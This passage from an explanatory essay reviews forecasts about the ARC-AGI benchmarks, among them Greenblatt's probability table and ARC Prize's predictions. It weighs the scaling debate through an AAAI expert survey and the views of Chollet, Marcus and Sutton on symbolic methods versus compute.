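Greenblatt gave probabilities for five outcomes, several of which compare a system with a typical crowd worker, someone paid online to attempt the puzzles. He guessed that such workers would score about 70% on the public evaluation tasks, while Li and colleagues later used an average of 60.2%.

| Greenblatt's forecast | Probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-generation models such as GPT-5 substantially raise ARC scores | 80% | Correct |
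| Such a model, with much better vision, beats the typical crowd worker using Greenblatt's method | 60% | Not tested directly, but Grok-4 alone scored 66.7% on hidden tasks |
| The same setup reaches 85% | 30% | Not tested directly, but other loops with Grok-4 reached 77.1% and 79.6% |
| Three top engineers with GPT-4o, $10 million of compute and a year beat the typical crowd worker for under $100 per task | 70% | Not tested, but a team using much smaller models reached 61.9% |
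| The same team reaches 85% | 35% | Not tested |

Only the first forecast has a clear outcome, and it was the safest. Results for the other systems suggest the forecasts about crowd workers were reasonable, but provide less evidence about the 85% mark.

In December 2024, Chollet of ARC Prize expected ARC-AGI-2 to cut o3's score to under 30% even at high compute. The released o3 did score lower, at 3% on medium effort. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the organisers wrongly expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the provider adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

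That run still cost much more than human testers, at about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize also predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas. That prediction is difficult to judge without knowing how companies trained the models that now do well on the benchmark, and the answer also depends on what counts as a new idea. Greenblatt thought it plausible that language models with tools and scaffolding could reach transformative AI after scaling "effective training compute" by a factor of 100 to 10 billion. Effective compute usually includes gains from better algorithms, so a tenfold increase in hardware and a tenfold gain in efficiency together count as a hundredfold increase. By that measure, a new training method can count as scaling.

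Greenblatt expected scale to solve ARC with "appropriate tools, resources and prompting/scaffolding", and never claimed that a model without tools would be enough. The success of hybrids therefore fits his forecast as well as Chollet's, and counts only against the stricter view that scale is enough without tools.

### Where the two camps stand

In a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The sampling error is about two points, but the wording is a bigger problem, because respondents could disagree about whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models, code tools and new training methods. The survey also predates most of the results on versions 2 and 3 of the benchmark. It is good evidence that scepticism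 was common among researchers in early 2025, but weak evidence about whether the sceptics were right.

Chollet continued to argue against relying on scaling alone after o3. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the era of simply scaling up models is over, and that the focus on size obscured the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence. He reviewed ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes a step change in capability but does not call the model AGI.

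Faisal reports that the organisers now plan ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Chollet says AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A test of invention may be hard for people too, in which case an AI's failure would be weak evidence about whether his condition had been met.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing advocate of neuro-symbolic AI, called Claude Code plainly neuro-symbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) and argued that adding some symbolic AI can do much more than scaling alone. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of games, but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

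ARC Prize published some of Astra's notes, which include plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` for changing the lengths of a game's coloured mechanisms. The notes are good evidence that symbols are useful for this kind of problem, but they don't settle whether anyone has to build symbolic machinery into a model. Astra wrote its shorthand in a harness that ran no code, and OpenAI has not explained how the model came to do so. If the habit emerged from general training, supporters of scaling can also cite it as evidence for their view.

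Marcus (2026) was more cautious about the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or only a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI had not said whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or revised it after feedback from Lean. The proofs are correct either way, but knowing this would help determine how much a refinement loop contributed.

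On the other side, Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, as saying that "the bitter lesson still applies to today's AI". His 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

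Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more compute, and program samplers use both. His argument counts against their hand-crafted parts, which have shrunk from the hand-picked grid operations of early solvers to Greenblatt's long prompts, and then to a sandbox in which GPT-6 Astra wrote its own solvers.
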